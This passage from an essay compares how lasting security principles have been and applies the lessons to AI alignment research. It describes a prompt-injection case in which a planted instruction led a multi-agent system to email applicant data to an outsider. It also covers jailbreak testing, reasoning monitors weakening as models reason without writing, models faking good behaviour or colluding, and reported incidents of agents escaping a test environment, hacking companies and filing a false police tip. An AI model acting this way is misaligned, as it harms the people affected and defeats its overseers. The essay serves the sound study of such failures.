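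They also found a serious flaw in how CaMeL agents work together. A user asked a group of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to someone called Julie on Slack, an office chat service. One agent read the database, which contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent pasted the resulting summary into its request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The researchers fixed this by passing outside data between agents through a separate channel, after which no attack in their tests succeeded.

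CaMeL's main drawback is that agents finish fewer tasks. *AgentArmor* (2025) reports that agents completed 48% of tasks with CaMeL and about 73% with no defence, though its researchers were promoting a rival system. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL cut the success rate of new attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest of any defence tested, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With a filter called PromptArmor, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. These percentages from *The Devil is in the Context* are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 test cases, so the gap between 2.5% and 7.5% may reflect only two attacks. Filters also have a poor record once attackers adapt to them.

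Much of this loss of performance probably arises because CaMeL plans before it reads. It can handle "send Julie the notes", but it can't plan for "do whatever this email asks", because the planning model never receives the email. Ma and colleagues found that agents without such a restriction are most vulnerable when handling open-ended requests like this one. The loss may shrink as models get better at planning, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found it modest for the strongest models they tested.

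*INFUSE* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It tested a simplified control, based on CaMeL's main idea, that only checked commands and left out the quarantined model. The control barely changed how often attacks succeeded, whereas extra training of the model helped measurably. The paper limits its conclusion to this partial version, and the result suggests that copying one part of a design may not provide the guarantee of the whole.

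### Limits on actions, not aims

Governments and companies have adopted the old vocabulary before anyone has solved these problems. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to a list of ten principles for managing AI agents, with least privilege first. Under these principles, an agent's permissions should change as its task changes, which goes beyond a fixed set of permissions and is subject to the GitLab problem.

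All these measures limit what a model can do without changing what it is trying to do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that its rules should hold whether a forbidden action comes from an attacker, a mistake or a model with the wrong goals. It also says that it does not address how to remove deceptive behaviour from models. It counts a forbidden action as a security violation only if the action goes ahead, so a model that tried to steal private files every day would meet that standard as long as it always failed.

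## What the lasting ideas share, and whether they lasted only by being vague

Machine learning is the last of the nine cases, and the table compares them all. The times in the last column start from different events, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Case | What lasted | What did not | Assumption that failed | Time to replacement or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design principles of 1975 | Least privilege and four others | Multics' protection rings | A manufacturer will keep building special hardware | About 15 years from the last hardware to the last shutdown |
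| Orange Book | Logging, and the reference monitor as an idea | The evaluation classes | Products stay the same long enough to evaluate | 16 years until the Common Criteria |
| Cryptography | Public attack, security games, reductions | DES, MD5, SHA-1, SIKE, HAWK | Nobody will find a faster attack or build a faster machine | One day for HAWK, 25 years for SHA-1 |
| Memory corruption | All five defences, used as layers | Trust in any single one | Programmers keep track of how long the data is | 37 years from the Morris worm until memory flaws fell below a fifth of Android's total |
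| Network perimeter | Complete mediation | Location as a sign of trust | People and data stay inside | 30 years from Cheswick's warning to NIST's publication |
| Spectre and Meltdown | The idea of a covert channel | Promises of secrecy that ignore timing | Discarded work leaves no trace | A Linux patch before disclosure for Meltdown; unfinished for Spectre |
| Reliability engineering | Fault trees and redundancy for parts that wear out | Invented failure rates for software | Failures are random and independent | 21 years from the Therac-25 fault tree to STPA |
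| Bridges | Safety factors, load tests, inquiries | Treating wind as a steady push | Effects that were small on earlier bridges stay small | 10 years from the Tacoma collapse to the new bridge |
| Machine learning | Adaptive attacks, and checks outside the model | Most individual defences | Attackers will reuse old attacks | Broken within a year in 2018; no dependable replacement yet |

Most of the ideas that lasted are either ways of testing something or rules about how two things should fit together, such as a program's permissions and its job. They aren't about a particular component, so they still apply when components are replaced. But applying them to a new technology takes a lot of work. Someone has to find out what a program does before they can apply least privilege to it, and an adaptive attack begins with a study of one particular defence.

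The defences against memory corruption are an exception, because they are mechanisms and all five are still in use. A mechanism can last a long time if nobody replaces the platform it protects. Billions of devices still run C code, so engineers have had no reason to give up canaries.

### Five causes of obsolescence

Attackers may become stronger gradually or suddenly. Machines that could search every DES key became far cheaper over two decades, and anyone could follow the trend. New ideas for attacks come without such warning, as when researchers broke SIKE a few weeks after NIST had chosen it for further study.

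A false assumption about a lower layer also takes effect immediately, and it can defeat protections that have little else in common, as Spectre did. Proofs also depend on such assumptions, though they narrow down where errors can be. *The HACMS program*, an article about a US defence project on proved software, reports that John Regehr found 325 bugs in C compilers by testing them with random programs. The bugs in CompCert, the compiler with a proof, were in a part that the proof did not cover and in CompCert's description of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the tests found none of the middle-stage errors in CompCert that they had found in every other compiler.

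The setting a technique was built for usually changes slowly. Employees and data moved outside company networks over many years, which gave companies time to react, though most didn't use it. The change is sudden when engineers move a technique to a new setting. Software reused from Ariane 4 failed 37 seconds into Ariane 5's first flight.

Cost also drives out techniques slowly, but its effect can reverse, whereas a broken technique such as MD5 will never become safe again. Buyers gradually moved away from systems in the highest Orange Book classes, although nobody had shown that these systems were easy to break into. AI models have since greatly reduced the expert time that proofs take, so methods that were too expensive in 1990 may be worth another look.

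The effects of scale build up slowly but may appear suddenly. Engineers built longer and longer bridges that stood, until one was long enough that a force they had neglected brought it down. In software, growth has mostly weakened techniques gradually. For example, least privilege became harder to apply as the number of permissions grew.

New attacks and false assumptions ended mainly mechanisms and guarantees. Principles lapsed because of cost or a changed setting, and some came back. No single event ended a principle the way a collision ended MD5 in any of the nine cases, though a sceptic can reply that no event could have.

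### Herley's argument

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made that reply most carefully in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). A break-in shows that a system was insecure, but no period without one shows that the system is secure, because the break-in may not have happened yet. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, and that doesn't prove the password safe.

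If a protective measure is sufficient for security, no system that uses it will ever suffer a bad outcome. One break-in at such a system refutes the claim. The claim that the measure is necessary means that every system without it will eventually suffer a bad outcome. To refute that, someone would have to show that a system without the measure will never suffer one, and nobody can ever confirm that about any system.

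| Claim about passwords | What would refute it | Can anyone observe that? |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve characters are enough | Someone guesses a twelve-character password | Yes |
| Twelve characters are necessary | A shorter password that nobody will ever guess | No |
| Twelve characters reduce account thefts over a year | Just as many thefts among people with twelve characters as among people with fewer | Yes, with enough people |

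People often fall back on the weaker claim that a measure "improves security". Herley argues that this is no easier to refute unless it specifies an outcome. If a study finds no difference between people who use the measure and people who don't, the measure's defenders can say it is a second line of defence, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. The attack may also be too rare for a study to detect the measure's effect. If the attack hits one user in a million each year and the measure halves that, a study would need to follow about 47 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

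Proofs don't solve the problem either, because they rest on assumptions about attackers. If a proof wrongly assumes that attackers can't do something, a successful attack exposes the mistake. But no event can show that it was too pessimistic to assume attackers can do something, such as steal the file of stored passwords.

As a result, advice accumulates. A new attack can justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify dropping one. Each measure may be reasonable alone, but following them all may be impossible. Experts tell people to choose a strong password for every account and never to reuse one. For 100 accounts with 40-bit passwords, that means memorising about 4,525 random bits, equivalent to 1,362 digits of pi. In the slides *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Herley attributes 4,000 of those bits to the passwords and the rest to remembering which password belongs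 to which account. No one knows which advice to drop first, either. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed greatly on which recommendations matter most.

A guarantee is a claim that some protection is sufficient, so one successful attack can refute it. Dusko Pavlovic wrote in *Towards a Science of Trust* (2015) that "every security claim has a lifetime", and the record supports this for guarantees. But people usually state a principle as something every system must do, which makes it a claim of necessity. If Herley is right, principles would outlive guarantees even if the principles were worthless.

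Böhme draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same asymmetry. He compares security tools to a fishing net that some fish will always slip through, and advises engineers to mend the net after each escape. This advice suits methods such as public attacks on ciphers, which regularly produce failures to learn from, but it doesn't help with a principle that no failure can contradict.

### Is security a science?

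Herley and Paul van Oorschot extended the complaint to the whole field in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017). They found that researchers often treat a proof about a model as a fact about a real system, leave assumptions unstated, and collect evidence for what they already believe instead of trying to refute it. They argue that a claim still needs evidence even if it is called a principle. They also mention a workshop whose organisers spent three years asking authors to state their hypotheses. The requests had almost no effect, because enforcing the rule would have left the workshop without papers.

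In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) reply that many such complaints rest on a philosophy of science that later scholars have largely modified or rejected. They recommend looking for intelligible explanations and evaluating them in many ways. By that standard there is a decent case for least privilege, since it is easy to understand why an attacker with fewer permissions steals less. Herley doesn't think his argument depends on settling the philosophical question. If a mistaken rule produces no evidence against itself, people will keep following it.

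### Principles that lapsed

Vagueness alone does not seem to make a principle last. By Smith's account, some principles on the 1975 list did not survive, and the more abstract lists that followed did no better.

This is only a partial answer to Herley. Nobody refuted the principle of keeping designs small. Companies ignored it for commercial reasons, and it may have been good advice the whole time. When a principle falls out of use, it shows that people find some principles more useful or affordable than others, but it doesn't show which ones are true.

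### Password rules that NIST withdrew

Password rules are a better test, because they were specific enough to be wrong. In 1978 Morris and Thompson noticed that users kept choosing English words, and recommended adding capital letters, digits and special characters. They assumed that this would push people towards random-looking strings. They also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which protected them well but made it hard to see what users were choosing. Herley and van Oorschot found few apparent attempts to check the assumption over the next three decades. When researchers did check it, they found that the rule did not have the predicted effect.

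Many organisations also forced people to change their passwords every few months, so that a stolen one would soon stop working. This helps only if a thief can't guess the new password from the old one, as they could if "tiger7" became "tiger8". An experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed that many new passwords were easy to guess this way. Herley and van Oorschot cite the experiment as a model of how to test a belief.

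NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid both rules. NIST had previously advised against regular changes but not forbidden them. Organisations that follow the guidelines must still make users change a password when there is evidence that someone has stolen it. They must also reject passwords on a list of common or leaked ones, and require at least 15 characters if the password is the only proof of identity.

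Security advice can therefore be withdrawn even though Herley's logic holds. NIST withdrew the password-change rule because an experiment refuted an assumption behind it, not because anyone had found a system that would stay secure forever without password changes. Any measure with a definite explanation of how it works can be tested in the same way. The explanation still has to be checked, because the password rules had sensible explanations too.

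The rule about special characters lasted 47 years, from Morris and Thompson's recommendation to NIST's ban, and that delay supports Herley's complaint. In an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), he said that some mistakes are unavoidable but that taking decades to notice them is not. People can also keep believing in a rule after it is withdrawn. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, Hickford (2024) asked NIST for plainer wording because many security professionals still believed that NIST recommended regular password changes.

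Saltzer and Schroeder advised in 1975 that protections should fit the way users think. A designer who took this seriously would have had reason to watch what people did with the new password rules. Their advice has held up better than the exact rules, but it was too vague to give anyone a definite prediction to check.

### Five flaws in OpenSSH

Least privilege led to a definite prediction about OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to distant computers. The part that handled each connection used to run with full administrator rights, so a mistake almost anywhere in it could give an outsider control of the machine. In 2002 Niels Provos and Markus Friedl divided that part in two. Provos announced the work in *Separating OpenSSH's Privileges For Safety* and hoped it would stop attackers from gaining extra rights.

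1. A small process called the monitor keeps the administrator's rights. It starts a second process, the worker, which has no special rights and can see only an empty directory.
2. The worker handles everything that arrives over the network, including whatever an attacker sends.
3. When the worker needs something that requires special rights, such as checking a password, it asks the monitor.
4. The monitor accepts only a few kinds of request at each stage, and shuts down if it receives any other.
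5. Once the user has logged in, a new worker takes over with that user's ordinary rights.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, then asked how this design would have handled five known flaws. Under the old design, each could give an attacker the administrator's rights. Anyone could reach three of them before logging in, and only logged-in users could reach the other two. Under the new design, all five were in the worker's part of the program, where they no longer gave those rights. One was in a compression library by other programmers, so no review of OpenSSH's own code would have found it. Two were discovered only after the new design existed, so its designers could not have fitted it to them.

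The prediction could have failed, because about a third of the code still runs in the monitor, where a serious flaw would give an attacker control of the whole machine. Provos and colleagues estimated from the line counts that the design would limit the damage from two thirds of future mistakes. If flaws are spread evenly over the code, the chance that all five would fall in the worker's 67.7% is about 14% (0.677⁵), and the chance that the two later ones would is about 46%. Five flaws are too few to show whether the worker's code has more than its share of flaws, though it may well, because it is the first to handle attackers' data.

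The three researchers were judging a design that two of them had built, and they did it by locating each mistake in the code. They also assumed that the operating system was secure. Still, this is much better evidence than a citation in a textbook. The change was also small and barely slowed logins. They altered about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added some 3,000, and an ordinary login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767. OpenSSH's notes now describe the separation as mandatory.

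Herley could answer that the study tested one design, not least privilege itself. If a flaw had appeared in the monitor, people would have blamed the designers for leaving too much code there, and nobody would have given up the principle. That is true, but many useful general ideas are just as hard to refute. Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientific theories must be refutable, once called Darwinism an untestable "metaphysical research programme" and later took it back. We have reason to trust a general idea when the specific claims people derive from it can fail and mostly don't. By that measure least privilege has some support, and more than most of the other principles on the 1975 list.

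### Copying and survivorship

Textbooks are weaker evidence than they appear. Smith reviewed 12 and found least privilege in almost all of them, but these were not 12 independent judgements. He shaped his own book around two sets of curriculum requirements. One was a US government training standard from 1994, which was still in force in 2012 although it "clearly shows its age". Authors who want official approval for their books have to cover what the standard lists, so a single standard can keep an idea in many textbooks whether or not the idea still works.

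A widely cited technique may also have little substance. In *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual*, Albrecht and Jensen (2020) examined a security testing manual that textbooks, standards and academic papers often refer to. The manual combines everything into a single security score. Albrecht and Jensen argue that the score is meaningless because security isn't a quantity of this kind, and that professionals should abandon the manual. So methods as well as principles can be accused of emptiness, and it can be harder to notice in a number than in a vague sentence.

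One way to reduce survivorship bias is to follow a complete list of principles from the day it appeared. Some principles on Kerckhoffs's list did not last, and neither did some on Saltzer and Schroeder's. Both lists are famous, so principles in general have probably fared worse. Survivorship bias explains much of why the surviving principles look so impressive as a group. It doesn't explain the OpenSSH result, which depends on where five flaws were rather than on who remembered the principle.

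### New wording for old principles

A principle may also seem to last because people keep changing what it means. Smith's article gives examples of harmless and harmful changes. Some books rename "separation of privilege" as "segregation of duties", but often keep the same definitions and examples. "Fail-safe defaults" has become "deny by default", which is clearer but narrower, since the original wording also applied to safety and control systems.

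The change from "psychological acceptability" to "least astonishment" did more damage. Smith judged that passwords fail the older principle, because people can't or won't use them as designers intend. They more or less pass the newer one, because after decades of use they no longer astonish anyone. The new wording thus made a persistent failure acceptable, although passwords hadn't improved. NIST's version of complete mediation, which allows one check per session, is also easier to satisfy than the original.

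Engineers applied least privilege first to people, then to applications, then to single functions, and the rule became stricter at each step. An arrangement that broke the rule for a whole application still breaks it for one function. A new interpretation is suspect mainly when it permits something the old one ruled out.

### Guides and labels

The charge of vagueness is fairest against principles that people bring up only after an accident, to name whatever went wrong. The same principle can guide design if someone states it exactly enough for a designer to use it beforehand to choose one design over another.

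| Advice | What it rejects beforehand | Guide or label |
|---|---|---|
| Give each function only the permissions its job requires | 25 of the 30 permissions in the task-management program on Amazon's service | Guide |
| Do not rely on a secret design | Any cipher that fails once someone has taken a chip apart | Guide |
| Keep private data from reaching the wrong place | Nothing, until someone defines "wrong place" | Label, until someone writes the rules |
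| Use several layers of defence | Only a design with a single layer | Mostly a label, unless someone also looks for a fault that defeats every layer |
| Share as little machinery as possible | Almost every fast processor | Too strict to follow as written |

Labelling an attack as a breach of the rule about private data explains little. All eleven attacks on AI products in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* broke that rule, and it was the only principle they all broke, so the label doesn't help tell one attack from another. Bell and LaPadula turned the same idea into specific guidance with their rules against reading up and writing down. Unlike a label, those rules constrained users, and they were awkward enough to drive them away.

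Herley suggests that people who recommend a measure should first try to say what evidence would change their minds. In slides from Carleton University (2018), van Oorschot similarly advises them to name the specific attacks a defence is claimed to stop. Provos and colleagues did roughly this for OpenSSH.

A principle can guide a decision even when the designer goes against it. When the Multics team broke the rule of fail-safe defaults, Saltzer wrote down the reason, so later designers could judge whether that reason still applied.

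## What the record suggests about AI alignment research

Alignment research has almost no record of its own. Researchers developed most of its techniques for one network design, the transformer, and nobody has seen how well those techniques work on a successor. But alignment knowledge comes in the same four kinds as security knowledge, so the nine cases give some idea of what to expect.

### Four kinds of alignment knowledge

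| Kind | Example | What the record would predict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Do not rely on a system's own report of its safety | People will keep citing it, but will follow it mainly when that is cheap | High for citation, moderate for use |
| Method | Have people try to make a safety technique fail | It will work on new kinds of model, though testers will need new attacks | Fairly high |
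| Guarantee | A monitor will notice a harmful plan, assuming that written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer | It will fail when the assumption does | High that it will fail, low about when |
| Mechanism | A tool fitted to one model's internals | Developers will replace it along with the model, or sooner | High |

The confidence levels are judgements, since nine famous cases can't supply a rate.

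The Therac-25 illustrates why the principle matters. After a massive overdose, its screen displayed a dose far below the one prescribed. A language model's statement that it is safe may be even weaker evidence, because a model trained to be honest may only have learned to appear honest. No new architecture could refute the principle, so people will almost certainly go on citing it. Following it is harder, because asking a model about itself takes much less work than finding out some other way.

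Adversarial testing has already carried over from one model to the next. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way round the protections of every system they tried. They needed minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules and several hours, roughly 40 times as long, to find one for a later model.

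Some of the testing that finds flaws in AI safeguards is now automated. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October with an automated system, based on its own comparison with bounties on its biological weapons filters.

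Public testing of this kind works well for jailbreaks because everyone can see whether the model gave the forbidden answer. Cryptographers had to agree on what counts as a successful attack before public testing could give clear results, and alignment researchers have not agreed on how to tell whether a model has the aims its developers intended. A model that behaved well only during tests would pass them. The method will probably last, but it may be least effective for checking a model's aims, which is the most important use.

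The guarantee in the table is already weakening. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers commonly have a second AI model read it for signs of trouble. This works only if the important reasoning appears in the text. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes at most, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40 minutes.

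Better models were apparently enough to cause this, without a change of architecture. Researchers are also tracking this assumption as it fails, whereas almost nobody had thought to check the one behind Spectre. In May 2026 Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, drew on interviews with 25 experts to describe how the conditions for overseeing AI might erode. Seven months later Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of those conditions were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Developers therefore have some warning, as users of DES did.

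Tools fitted to a model's internals become obsolete soonest. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic introduced the J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model is representing partway through its calculation. For each layer of the neural network, the J-lens uses a table of numbers that describes how small changes in that layer affect the model's later calculations, averaged over many positions in text. These numbers come from one model and describe only that model.

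By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had an improved version. It sorts the activity in each layer into clusters, fits a separate table to each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. The first version therefore lasted less than a year before its developers improved on it. Stack canaries have protected C programs for decades, but AI companies replace their models far more often than programmers replace C. The recipe for fitting the tables should last longer than the tables themselves, because researchers can repeat it on any network with similar layers.

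### Alignment techniques that fail together

Developers don't expect any single technique to be enough, and both Google DeepMind and OpenAI say that they rely on defence in depth. Extra layers add little if the same fault defeats all of them. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examine how far this applies to alignment. They take seven techniques and consider whether each could fail under seven conditions:

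- Cost: the technique is so expensive, or weakens the model so much, that developers skip it.
- Capability: models become far more capable than people, or improve in a sudden jump.
- Pretence: a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check each other cooperate instead.
- Spread: training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
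- Judging: checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Transfer: good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they like | Capability, pretence, spread, judging, transfer |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written rules | Capability, pretence, collusion, spread, judging, transfer |
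| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | Capability, pretence, collusion, spread, judging, transfer |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, spread, judging, transfer; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find internal patterns for concepts such as honesty, and alter them | Pretence, transfer |
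| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, then uses the results to train a stronger one | Cost, transfer |

A developer who combined human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training would have three layers of protection, but any of five conditions could defeat all three. Dung and Mai trace this to the fact that all three techniques adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge body of text. That makes the techniques easy to add, but it also gives them the same weaknesses. If a new kind of AI learned in some other way, all three might stop working at once.

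Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. According to the table, transfer is the only condition that could clearly defeat both. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose system, or that the two techniques work together. Cost differs from the other conditions because a second layer adds to it and can't make up for it.

A technique that often fails can be more worth researching than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances from the techniques already in use. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve, such as a way of training AI agents not to resist being shut down, which developers could adopt if resistance became a serious problem. NIST did something similar when it started the SHA-3 competition while SHA-2 was still sound. But switching training methods might mean building a new model from scratch.

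Dung and Mai's analysis is a first attempt, which they describe as exploratory and uncertain. An entry in their table means that a technique has a real chance of failing under that condition, but not how large the chance is. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to pretence, yet a particular model's pretence might defeat only one of them. The table therefore can't be used to work out the share of failures with a common cause, which an engineer would need to calculate the risk. The paper is also inconsistent in places. The table does not list pretence or collusion as a condition under which iterated amplification may fail, but Dung and Mai write in the text that the weaker AIs it uses may be prone to both.

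Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and other controls that limit the harm a badly aligned model can do, though they think these are promising additional layers because they work so differently. Designs that treat a model as untrusted, such as CaMeL, belong in this group. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning does too, but it depends on the assumption that AISI found to be weakening.

### Is security a good guide to alignment?

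Part of the case for learning from security comes from practitioners' experience. elspood's *Security Mindset* collects lessons from more than twenty years of attacking and defending software. On one client's website, text typed by a visitor could run as code in a browser. The proper fix was to change how the site displayed that text. Instead, the client wrote increasingly complicated filters to block elspood's latest example, and elspood reported the same flaw every year. Filters against prompt injection have had a similar history.

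elspood still recommends keeping lists of known attacks, because engineers needed to see a great many examples of this flaw before they understood the right repair. The best repairs made a whole class of mistakes impossible. Buffer overflows, for example, disappeared from web applications once programmers could no longer manage memory directly. After years of looking, elspood had found repairs of this kind for only about 80% of web application flaws, and doubted that AI researchers would accept the restrictions involved.

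Another lesson is about organisations. The best predictor of how many security flaws a company's software had was how strongly its leaders supported security work. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a security flaw as closed without fixing it. This is probably the safest lesson to apply to AI alignment, since it doesn't depend on neural networks resembling ordinary software.

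The researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that trained networks don't resemble computer security systems, and that intuitions from security mislead people about them. Changing the order of steps in a cipher usually ruins it, but swapping two neighbouring layers of a transformer does little damage. If a model is trained separately on two tasks, researchers can add the two sets of changes together and get a model that is good at both. They can also double a model's size without redesigning everything else, and larger models are often more robust.

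Pope's main objection was that training has no adversary. If a security filter blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers study it and soon it blocks almost none. If a training technique produces a well-behaved model 99% of the time, it should keep doing so, because the training process doesn't search for ways around it. Users do attack models, but in Pope's view the models were not attacking themselves. Pope also argued that good character doesn't require perfect resistance to attack, since torture or exhaustion could make almost any decent person behave badly.

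Critics replied that training itself could produce the adversary. A technique might stop working once a model is capable enough to reason about it. Pope accepted that a badly aligned AI would be an adversary, and the critics accepted that the mathematics of training is not one. They still disagreed about how often ordinary training produces a badly aligned model. Developers mostly need reliable training if this is rare, but they need to think like security engineers from the start if it is common.

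Pope's 99% argument is strongest for a technique that developers apply once and leave alone, and weaker when a safety check becomes part of training. Training searches for whatever scores well, so it can find the gaps in a check even when no one is hostile. A model can score well on a check for deception either by being honest or by deceiving in a way that the check misses. Dung and Mai fear that representation engineering could teach models to deceive more effectively for this reason.

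Events in 2026 have also weakened the claim that the danger comes from users, by showing that an agent can cause serious trouble without an attacker directing it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which AI agents took sustained action against real people, which their task did not call for. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists other incidents. Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies. These cases don't show how often training produces such behaviour, and in AISI's test only a small number of runs went wrong.

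Much of the record would matter even if Pope were right about adversaries. Nobody attacked Ariane 5 or the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Both failed because engineers had stretched a successful design too far. Pope's observation that larger models often behave better is evidence, but bridge engineers had also seen a long run of larger bridges stand before Tacoma Narrows collapsed.

A more general complaint is that people use analogies in place of evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about a well-known book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. They expected evidence and found vague theory and long parables. They have a stake in this, since critics say their own work on AI is dangerous. But the complaint is partly fair here, since the nine cases can't show how likely an AI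 catastrophe is. The cases are more useful for suggesting what to check, such as whether two protections share a weakness.

### Differences from the nine cases

In every case except machine learning, what engineers were protecting or testing was passive. A cipher or a bridge doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it. An AI agent can respond to its situation, including signs that somebody is testing it. Test results are therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a bridge, unless researchers can also find out why the agent behaved as it did.

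The AI systems that need controlling also become more capable with each new model, so a protection that passed its tests on one model has to be tested again on the next. DES never changed, which let cryptographers estimate when it would be broken. The same progress in AI helps defenders, as Anthropic's automated testing and its proofs for 123 libraries show, but whether it helps them enough is uncertain.

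Alignment researchers have had few chances to learn from a change of technology. Cryptographers have seen dozens of algorithms broken, but the move to transformers is arguably the only generation change since modern deep learning began. One practice, adaptive attack, did carry over from the image classifiers of 2018 to language models. This is slightly encouraging but very weak evidence that it will survive the next change. The formula that gave a method with ten successes an 11/12 chance of another gives adaptive attack, with one success, a 2/3 chance.

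The most serious difference is that some AI failures may be impossible to repair. Nearly all the lasting methods in the record improved through failure. Cryptographers withdrew broken algorithms, and engineers replaced the collapsed bridge at Tacoma with a better one. elspood fears that alignment researchers will have to imagine most of their examples, because the first real catastrophe could kill everyone.

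So far the record of AI agents is a little better than that. The incidents of 2026 were real failures that people could learn from. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' access to the internet, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most testing about two months after reporting the incident. Bridge inquiries worked in much the same way. But engineers can learn about a large failure from small ones only if both have similar causes, and a model capable enough to cause a catastrophe might fail in ways that weaker models never did.

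### Durable work or useful work

Researchers have to decide how much effort to put into ideas that could outlast the transformer. Principles last longest, but they protect very little on their own, and the AI models in Liao and Xing's study also needed specific guidelines. Someone who knew Android well had to write those guidelines, and someone will have to rewrite them when Android changes.

Theoretical research is durable in a different way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate a model's rate of catastrophic failure without waiting for it to fail. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the plan in four steps.

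1. Watch a model during training to detect structure as it forms.
2. Use that structure to improve a program that estimates the model's behaviour from its workings.
3. Give the program a description of the situations the model will meet, and have it estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model further to reduce that estimate.

ARC's estimate would not need even one example of the failure, so it would avoid the limit that reliability engineers met when they tried to demonstrate very low failure rates by testing. It also wouldn't obviously depend on the transformer, since the plan mentions only a trained model and its inputs. But Winer calls the plan a "hoped-for pipeline", and several of its parts don't exist yet, so it can't protect anyone until they do.

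Two leading teams have recently moved the other way. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, used to aim mainly for a complete account of how a model works. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is partly because the company increasingly needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, and partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so somebody has to look inside them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made about a year earlier.

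Lindy's law is only a rough guide, but it suggests this is a reasonable bet. A nine-year-old design has about an 86% chance of lasting another 18 months (9/10.5), so a tool that depends on the transformer and can be useful within that time will probably be useful before the design is replaced. For a ten-year project, the chance that the transformer lasts until the end is only about 47% (9/19). Short projects can therefore be specific to today's models, but long ones should depend on them as little as possible. The worst choice is a long project that is useful only for the present architecture, and a complete account of one model's mechanisms could easily become one.

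Short-lived work can also have lasting benefits. Attacks on individual image defences are of little interest now, but researchers learned from them to use adaptive attacks routinely. The five defences against memory corruption made attacks harder for years before safer languages were ready. Investigations of misbehaving models may also have lasting benefits for alignment if researchers publish how they reached their conclusions as well as what they found.

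Moving too many people onto urgent problems would leave too few working on problems that may matter later. Companies have strong commercial reasons to fix today's models and much weaker reasons to pay for research on a design that may never arrive. Public funding makes more sense for that research, and Dung and Mai make a similar argument for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which private companies may find too expensive. Cryptographers started on post-quantum algorithms long before anyone had a quantum computer that could break the old ones, and switching to the new algorithms will still take years.

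Some of the most useful long-term work takes fairly little effort. A team that builds a tool for present models can list the tool's assumptions and regularly measure whether they still hold. The seL4 researchers documented their assumptions well, but their list did not lead anyone to look for Spectre. AISI has done both for written reasoning, so developers learned that the assumption was weakening while they still had time to work on alternatives.
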